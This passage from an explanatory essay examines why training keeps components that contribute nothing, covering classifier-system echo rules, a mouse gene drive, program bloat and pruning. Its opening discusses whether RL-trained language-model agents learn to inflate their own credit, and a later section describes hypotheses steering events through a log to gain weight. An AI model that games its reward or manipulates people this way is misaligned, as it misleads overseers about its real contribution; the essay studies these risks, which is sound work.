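None of these studies reports a model that learned to inflate its own credit. Yin and colleagues guarded against over-citing, and Li and colleagues limited the effect of ratings because they can be "noisy or exploitable", but neither group measured the risk of self-crediting.

The closest observation comes from training Qwen3-8B with Self-Credit but without the extra penalty for repeated failures. The model searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer, which Yin and colleagues say was "likely caused by over-optimizing for the credit boost". The arithmetic supports this explanation, since without that penalty a useless cited step that appears in two attempts gains 0.13 each time. ECHO, an earlier method that credits steps the model selects, but only in successful attempts, gives similar evidence. Its 8-billion-parameter agent averaged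 63 steps per question, against 38 for Self-Credit, and answered fewer questions correctly.

A simpler explanation, however, is that the penalty may have been too weak to stop the model from repeating fruitless searches. Yin and colleagues don't report how many steps the model cited as training went on, so either explanation could be correct. Recording that number, and SEPO's self-ratings on questions where every attempt succeeds, would be an easy way to look for self-crediting. If either rose while the agents' measured contribution stayed the same, a model would have learned to take unearned credit.

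## Why does training keep components that contribute nothing?

A component may receive unearned credit once by luck, but to remain after thousands of updates, it has to survive whatever the training method does to weaken or delete components. Some useless components survive without receiving any credit, for several reasons that each apply only under certain conditions.

| Why the component stays | Condition | Example |
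|---|---|---|
| Its credit exceeds the cost of staying | Credit does not depend on contribution | The echo, which takes half the opener's income |
| Nothing pushes either way | Keeping it costs almost nothing, and removing it gains almost nothing | A network unit with zero gradient, or a reasoning agent whose blank replies rarely lose a point |
| Other components depend on it | Removal does damage before the others can adapt | The memory-setting agent in the maze |
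| Past credit brings more chances to earn | Old credit outlasts the next real test | H59, with its Worth of 999 |
| Selection among the parts outweighs selection on the whole | The part multiplies inside systems faster than those systems lose to others | Selfish DNA |

### A group of parasites

The robot example shows how payment and breeding work together. If n echoes post "door ready" alongside the opener without helping to open the door, the walker divides its payment of 100 among n + 1 rules:

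income of each rule = 100 / (n + 1)

| Echoes | Income of each rule | Settled strength of each rule | Chance that the next parent is an echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1000 | 0% |
| 1 | 50 | 500 | 50% |
| 3 | 25 | 250 | 75% |
| 9 | 10 | 100 | 90% |

The last column assumes that the genetic algorithm chooses parents from this group in proportion to strength. The opener and the echoes are equally strong, so the algorithm is equally likely to choose any of them.

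New echoes can arise easily. In their patent *Method of controlling a classifier system*, Holland and Burks point out that if a new rule happens to post a message that a strong rule responds to, the bucket brigade then strengthens the new rule. They present this as a way for useful partnerships to form, but an echo could form the same way.

Suppose the group has a fixed number of places, and each new copy replaces a random member. Eventually every member will descend from one original rule. All the rules are equally strong, so each is equally likely to be that ancestor. With three echoes and one opener, the ancestor is an echo 75% of the time. Copying errors make the echoes even more likely to take over, because a random change can easily break the part of a rule that opens the door but will rarely repair it.

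While any opener remains, the door still opens and the robot may still earn 100, so the coming failure doesn't show in its score. Once the last opener is gone, the door stays shut, the walker stops paying, and the echoes go broke together. The robot may fail even earlier if a rival outbids the weakened opener.

A flat tax doesn't selectively remove rules that contribute nothing. If rules split a reward of 100 equally, a tax of 20 per run limits the group to five, since six would earn less than 17 each, but it doesn't affect which five remain. A tax of 60 leaves room for only one. A useful opener and an echo that contributes nothing would each earn 50, lose 60 and weaken at the same rate, so the system is as likely to delete the opener as the echo. If it deletes the opener first, the echo earns nothing and is soon deleted too.

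Holland and Burks proposed taxes to remove other kinds of useless rule. A head tax on every rule removes those that never bid. A bid tax removes rules that bid often but seldom win, and a producer tax removes rules that win and post messages but are seldom rewarded. An echo that runs alongside the opener bids, wins and gets paid, so none of these taxes singles it out. Their bidding formula may even help the echo at first. A rule bids more when the messages it responds to have a larger total of bids behind them, and the echo's bid counts towards that total.

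The opener and the echo earn different amounts only when one runs without the other. Suppose that in every ten runs, the program silences the echo once and the opener once. The opener earns 50 on eight runs and 100 on the run without the echo, an average of 55.6 over its nine runs. The echo earns 50 on eight runs and nothing on the run without the opener, an average of 44.4. Breeding by strength then favours the opener, and a tax of 50 would eliminate only the echo. Silencing the opener loses one payoff in ten. The program would also have to start silencing rules early, because with three echoes all four rules earn far less than 50 and the same tax would eliminate them all.

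### Living on past credit

A rule's strength affects both how much it bids and how often it breeds, so an early success can keep helping it after it has stopped being useful. If a useless rule had a strength of 1000 and the other 99 rules each had a strength of 100, the genetic algorithm would choose the useless rule as a parent 9% of the time and each of the others 0.9% of the time.

How long the rule keeps its strength depends on how often it runs. If it starts at 1000, bids a tenth of its strength on each run and earns nothing, it falls below 100 after 22 runs. If it never runs, its strength stays at 1000 unless there is a head tax. A tax of 1 per step would reduce it to zero in 1000 steps.

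Other rules can also protect a poor rule from its own mistakes. Holland described general rules that are often wrong, and more specific exception rules that outbid them where they fail. Suppose a general rule is right in two situations out of ten and earns 100 each time it is right. On its own it averages 20, so its strength settles at 200. If exception rules take over the other eight situations, it runs only when it is right, and its strength rises to 1000. This is reasonable credit for the work it still does, and Holland counted the arrangement as an advantage. But the rule's strength no longer reflects how badly it would do in the other situations, so if the exception rules disappeared, it would win turns that it should lose.

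### When a part gains faster than its host loses

Selection on the whole system can remove a parasite only if the harm to the system outweighs the parasite's gain within it. Researchers can measure both in wild mice. In *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, Manser, König and Lindholm (2020) tracked the t haplotype, a variant of mouse chromosome 17, in one population for four and a half years.

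A male with one copy of the t haplotype passes it to about 90% of his young, instead of the usual half, because it disables sperm that carry the ordinary version of the chromosome. Carrier females pass it to half of theirs. Embryos with two copies die, so a carrier female that mates only with a carrier male loses about 40% of her litter.

While the t haplotype is rare, carriers almost always mate with non-carriers, so few embryos inherit two copies. In a population of stable size, the number of carriers then changes each generation by roughly this factor:

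growth = 0.5 + 0.9 × w

Here w is the number of young a carrier male fathers, relative to other males. If w is 1, the number of carriers grows by 40% per generation. It shrinks only if w is below 0.56, because selection on males outweighs the t haplotype's advantage inside them only when carriers father over 44% fewer young than other males.

Without that loss, the share of carriers among newborns would grow until the deaths of embryos with two copies stopped it at 66%. Manser and colleagues found that only 11.8% of 3,126 newborns were carriers.

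They attribute the difference to females that mate with several males. Disabling rival sperm helps the t haplotype inside one male, but it puts that male at a disadvantage when his sperm compete with another male's. In laboratory trials, carrier males fathered only about 11% of the young when competing with a normal male. If a share p of females mate with two males, w is about 1 − 0.77p, and carriers decline once p exceeds 57%. The fuller model gives 58%, close to this rough calculation. Manser and colleagues estimated that 61% of females in the population mated with more than one male.

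At 61%, the formula gives a decline of only about 2% per generation, and both the estimate and the threshold are uncertain by several percentage points. The data therefore support the explanation better than they support the prediction that the t haplotype will die out in this population. Carriers also seem to leave the population more often than other mice do, which could account for some of the decline.

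The comparison with learning systems fails in several ways. The t haplotype harms its rivals, whereas an echo leaves the opener intact and only takes a share of its reward. Inheritance is also random with respect to merit, while credit assignment is supposed to reward contribution. Finally, mice compete with other mice, but developers usually train a single large network, so no competitor can replace it if a useless part slows it down.

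### Hypotheses that make events harder to predict

Demski describes a similar conflict inside a system that only makes predictions, and calls it "Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction". A Bayesian predictor gives each hypothesis a weight and averages their forecasts using those weights. After each event, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

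If the hypotheses can't affect events, the more accurate ones gain weight. Demski imagines that they can also write to a diagnostic log that people read. Because the weights depend on relative accuracy, a hypothesis would gain little weight from a message that made events easier for every hypothesis to predict, but a lot from one that caused events only it expected.

Suppose a clerk uses blue labels on nine days out of ten and red ones on the tenth, and every hypothesis correctly gives blue a probability of 0.9 and red 0.1. Then hypothesis M starts printing "use red today" in the log, and the clerk complies. M now gives red 0.9 while the others still give it 0.1, so each red day multiplies M's weight by nine relative to theirs. After three red days, M's share of the total weight has risen from 1% to 88%. The predictor's overall performance is worse than before, because it gives red probabilities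 of only 0.11, 0.17 and 0.46 on those days, whereas it used to give 0.9 to the colour the clerk used on most days.

With only one such hypothesis, the predictor soon recovers, because M now dominates and predicts its own red days well. The harm lasts if there are two. Suppose another hypothesis prints requests for green, the clerk follows the two requests on alternate days, and each hypothesis gives 0.9 to its own colour and 0.1 to the other's. Each gains weight on its own day and loses it on the next. Once the two hold nearly all the weight in equal shares, the probability the predictor gives to the colour that occurs alternates between 0.5 and 0.18. The hypotheses that predict blue do worse than either, so they can't regain their weight, even though the predictor was more accurate when they dominated.

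A removal test could mislead here if the tester set M's weight to zero but left its messages in the log. The clerk would still use red labels and the forecasts would get worse, so M would look valuable. The tester has to remove the messages as well.

Demski admits that the name is hyperbole, since nothing in the model dies out. The argument also applies only when predictions or messages affect later events, so it doesn't cover a fixed set of training data. But a separate log isn't necessary if people act on the forecasts themselves. The idea that the same thing could happen inside a neural network is much more speculative, because parts of the network would have to compete like separate hypotheses, and gradient descent adjusts all the parts together.

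### Code that does nothing

Genetic programming gives the clearest evidence that useless parts can accumulate without taking credit from other parts. It scores whole programs, so individual pieces of code receive no credit that a useless piece could divert. Evolved programs still tend to fill up with useless code. Researchers call this growth "bloat" and the useless pieces "introns", after stretches of DNA that don't code for protein.

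Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, measured how much of an evolved program affects its results. They evolved formulas for five prediction problems over 100 generations, with no limit on length. In each generation, they made a simplified copy of every formula, replacing any part with the shortest part of the same formula that gave the same results on the training data. For example, x + x + x could become 3 × x, and a long expression multiplied by zero would disappear. The original formulas were on average two to three times as long as the simplified ones. This may overstate the waste somewhat, because parts that made no difference on the training data could still matter on new data.

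Banzhaf and Bakurov review several explanations for bloat. One is hitchhiking, in which useless code happens to sit next to useful code and spreads with it. Another is that any behaviour has a shortest program but no longest one. Once the search stops finding improvements, it wanders among programs with equal scores, most of which are long.

Another explanation is that useless code protects useful code. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces this idea to Andrew Singleton. Breeding alters programs at random places, so it is less likely to damage the working part of a program that has more useless code.

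In *The Struggle for Existence*, Stevenson (2023) tested the protection theory directly. Simulated animals searched for food, each following a program of up to 27 instructions. In one setting, every animal died after carrying out its first two instructions, which were to reproduce and to move, so later instructions never ran. After about 20,000 generations, longer programs had replaced the two-instruction program, even though both behaved identically.

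A newborn's program had a 1 in 30 chance of a mutation at a random position. In a two-instruction program, every mutation hits working code, so about 3.3% of newborns are damaged. In a 20-instruction program where only the first two instructions do anything, a tenth of mutations hit working code, so about 0.33% are damaged. Stevenson then changed the procedure so that each instruction had its own fixed chance of mutating. Extra code no longer protected the first two instructions, and the longer programs lost their advantage. This is strong evidence that protection explains the advantage in that simulation, though it doesn't rule out the other explanations elsewhere.

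Unused instructions also complicate the meaning of "contributes nothing". Deleting them would not change what an animal does, so their marginal contribution is zero. But they benefit its descendants, which would suffer more harmful mutations without them.

This protection has no obvious counterpart in gradient descent, which doesn't copy a network with random errors. A unit with zero gradient may survive in a network, but it doesn't shield the other units. Introns are also a poor model for the echo, because they are carried along in a program that succeeds or fails as a whole, while the echo reduces the opener's reward.

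Bloat is less obvious when language models do the rewriting. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs in which a language model repeatedly edited programs and a search method kept promising versions. In the typical run on mathematical tasks, the best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On programming-contest tasks, the length barely changed. This is much less than the unchecked growth in older systems, but the runs lasted only 100 steps, and length alone doesn't show how much of the code was useful.

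However, deleted code often came back. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same line of descent, typically five steps before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of these lines were probably useful, and some, such as a lone closing bracket, may have been too common for their return to mean much. But the finding suggests that deleting a useless part once may not keep it out if the system that writes new parts has no record of the deletion.

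### Removing useless components

Pruning means deleting a component and keeping the change if performance doesn't drop. It suits components that stay because nothing removes them, such as introns in a finished program. However, *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites an earlier finding that removing introns in every generation made genetic programming perform significantly worse, as the protection theory would predict. The *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review* also warns that early removal can be harmful. Pruning after evolution has finished avoids this problem, because the program no longer needs protection from mutations.

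Pruning can go too far. Banzhaf and Bakurov also tried merging parts whose results were similar but not identical. This made the formulas 10 to 20 times shorter, but the best ones lost almost all the improvement they had gained from evolution. Small effects can add up, so a designer should test the whole program again after pruning.

Better records of what each component does could make pruning more precise. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) tested a system that shows the language model which component changes affected which measures of performance. On ten datasets, the system matched the final score of AdaEvolve, a rival method, after a median of 31 steps out of 100. Part of the gain came from showing the model more measures, and faster improvement isn't direct evidence that the system removed useless components.

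Penalties work best against useless components when they apply to the resources those components use. In most of Stevenson's settings, useless instructions used up turns that an animal needed for finding food, and programs that ran them died out. The bloat appeared only where the extra instructions never ran and so used no turns. A penalty for running code would not affect them, but a penalty for storing it would. Neither penalty would distinguish an echo from an opener that uses the same resources, unless the program also tested the two rules separately.

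Competition between whole systems can remove parasites that harm their hosts, as the mice suggest. *The Credit Assignment Problem* compares the Pittsburgh approach to consumers choosing between companies, which drives ineffective companies out of business. Customers can do this without knowing which employee was idle, but they have to notice the difference in quality, and small differences are hard to detect. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of tasks and a parasite lowers this to 79%. Each version would have to attempt about 13,000 tasks before the expected gap was twice its random error. If the parasite lowered success by ten percentage points instead, about 150 tasks would be enough. Mildly harmful parasites can therefore survive competition for a long time, and harmless ones can survive it indefinitely.

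None of these methods is safe if other components have come to depend on the useless one. The team that waits for a dispatcher to write "ready" scores 80 with the dispatcher and 0 without it, so pruning would restore the dispatcher and competition would favour teams that have one. The other components need retraining first. For example, the training program could leave the dispatcher out of one task in ten. The average score would drop to 72 at first, but the other components would practise starting on their own. Once they scored 80 with or without the dispatcher, it could be removed.

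This works only if the others sometimes try starting without the signal. If they always wait, they earn zero reward on every task without the dispatcher, so training has no success to reinforce. A designer might then have to show them examples of starting unprompted. The designer also has to retrain the right component. In the maze, that is the north-moving agent, not the memory-setting agent that works around its defect.
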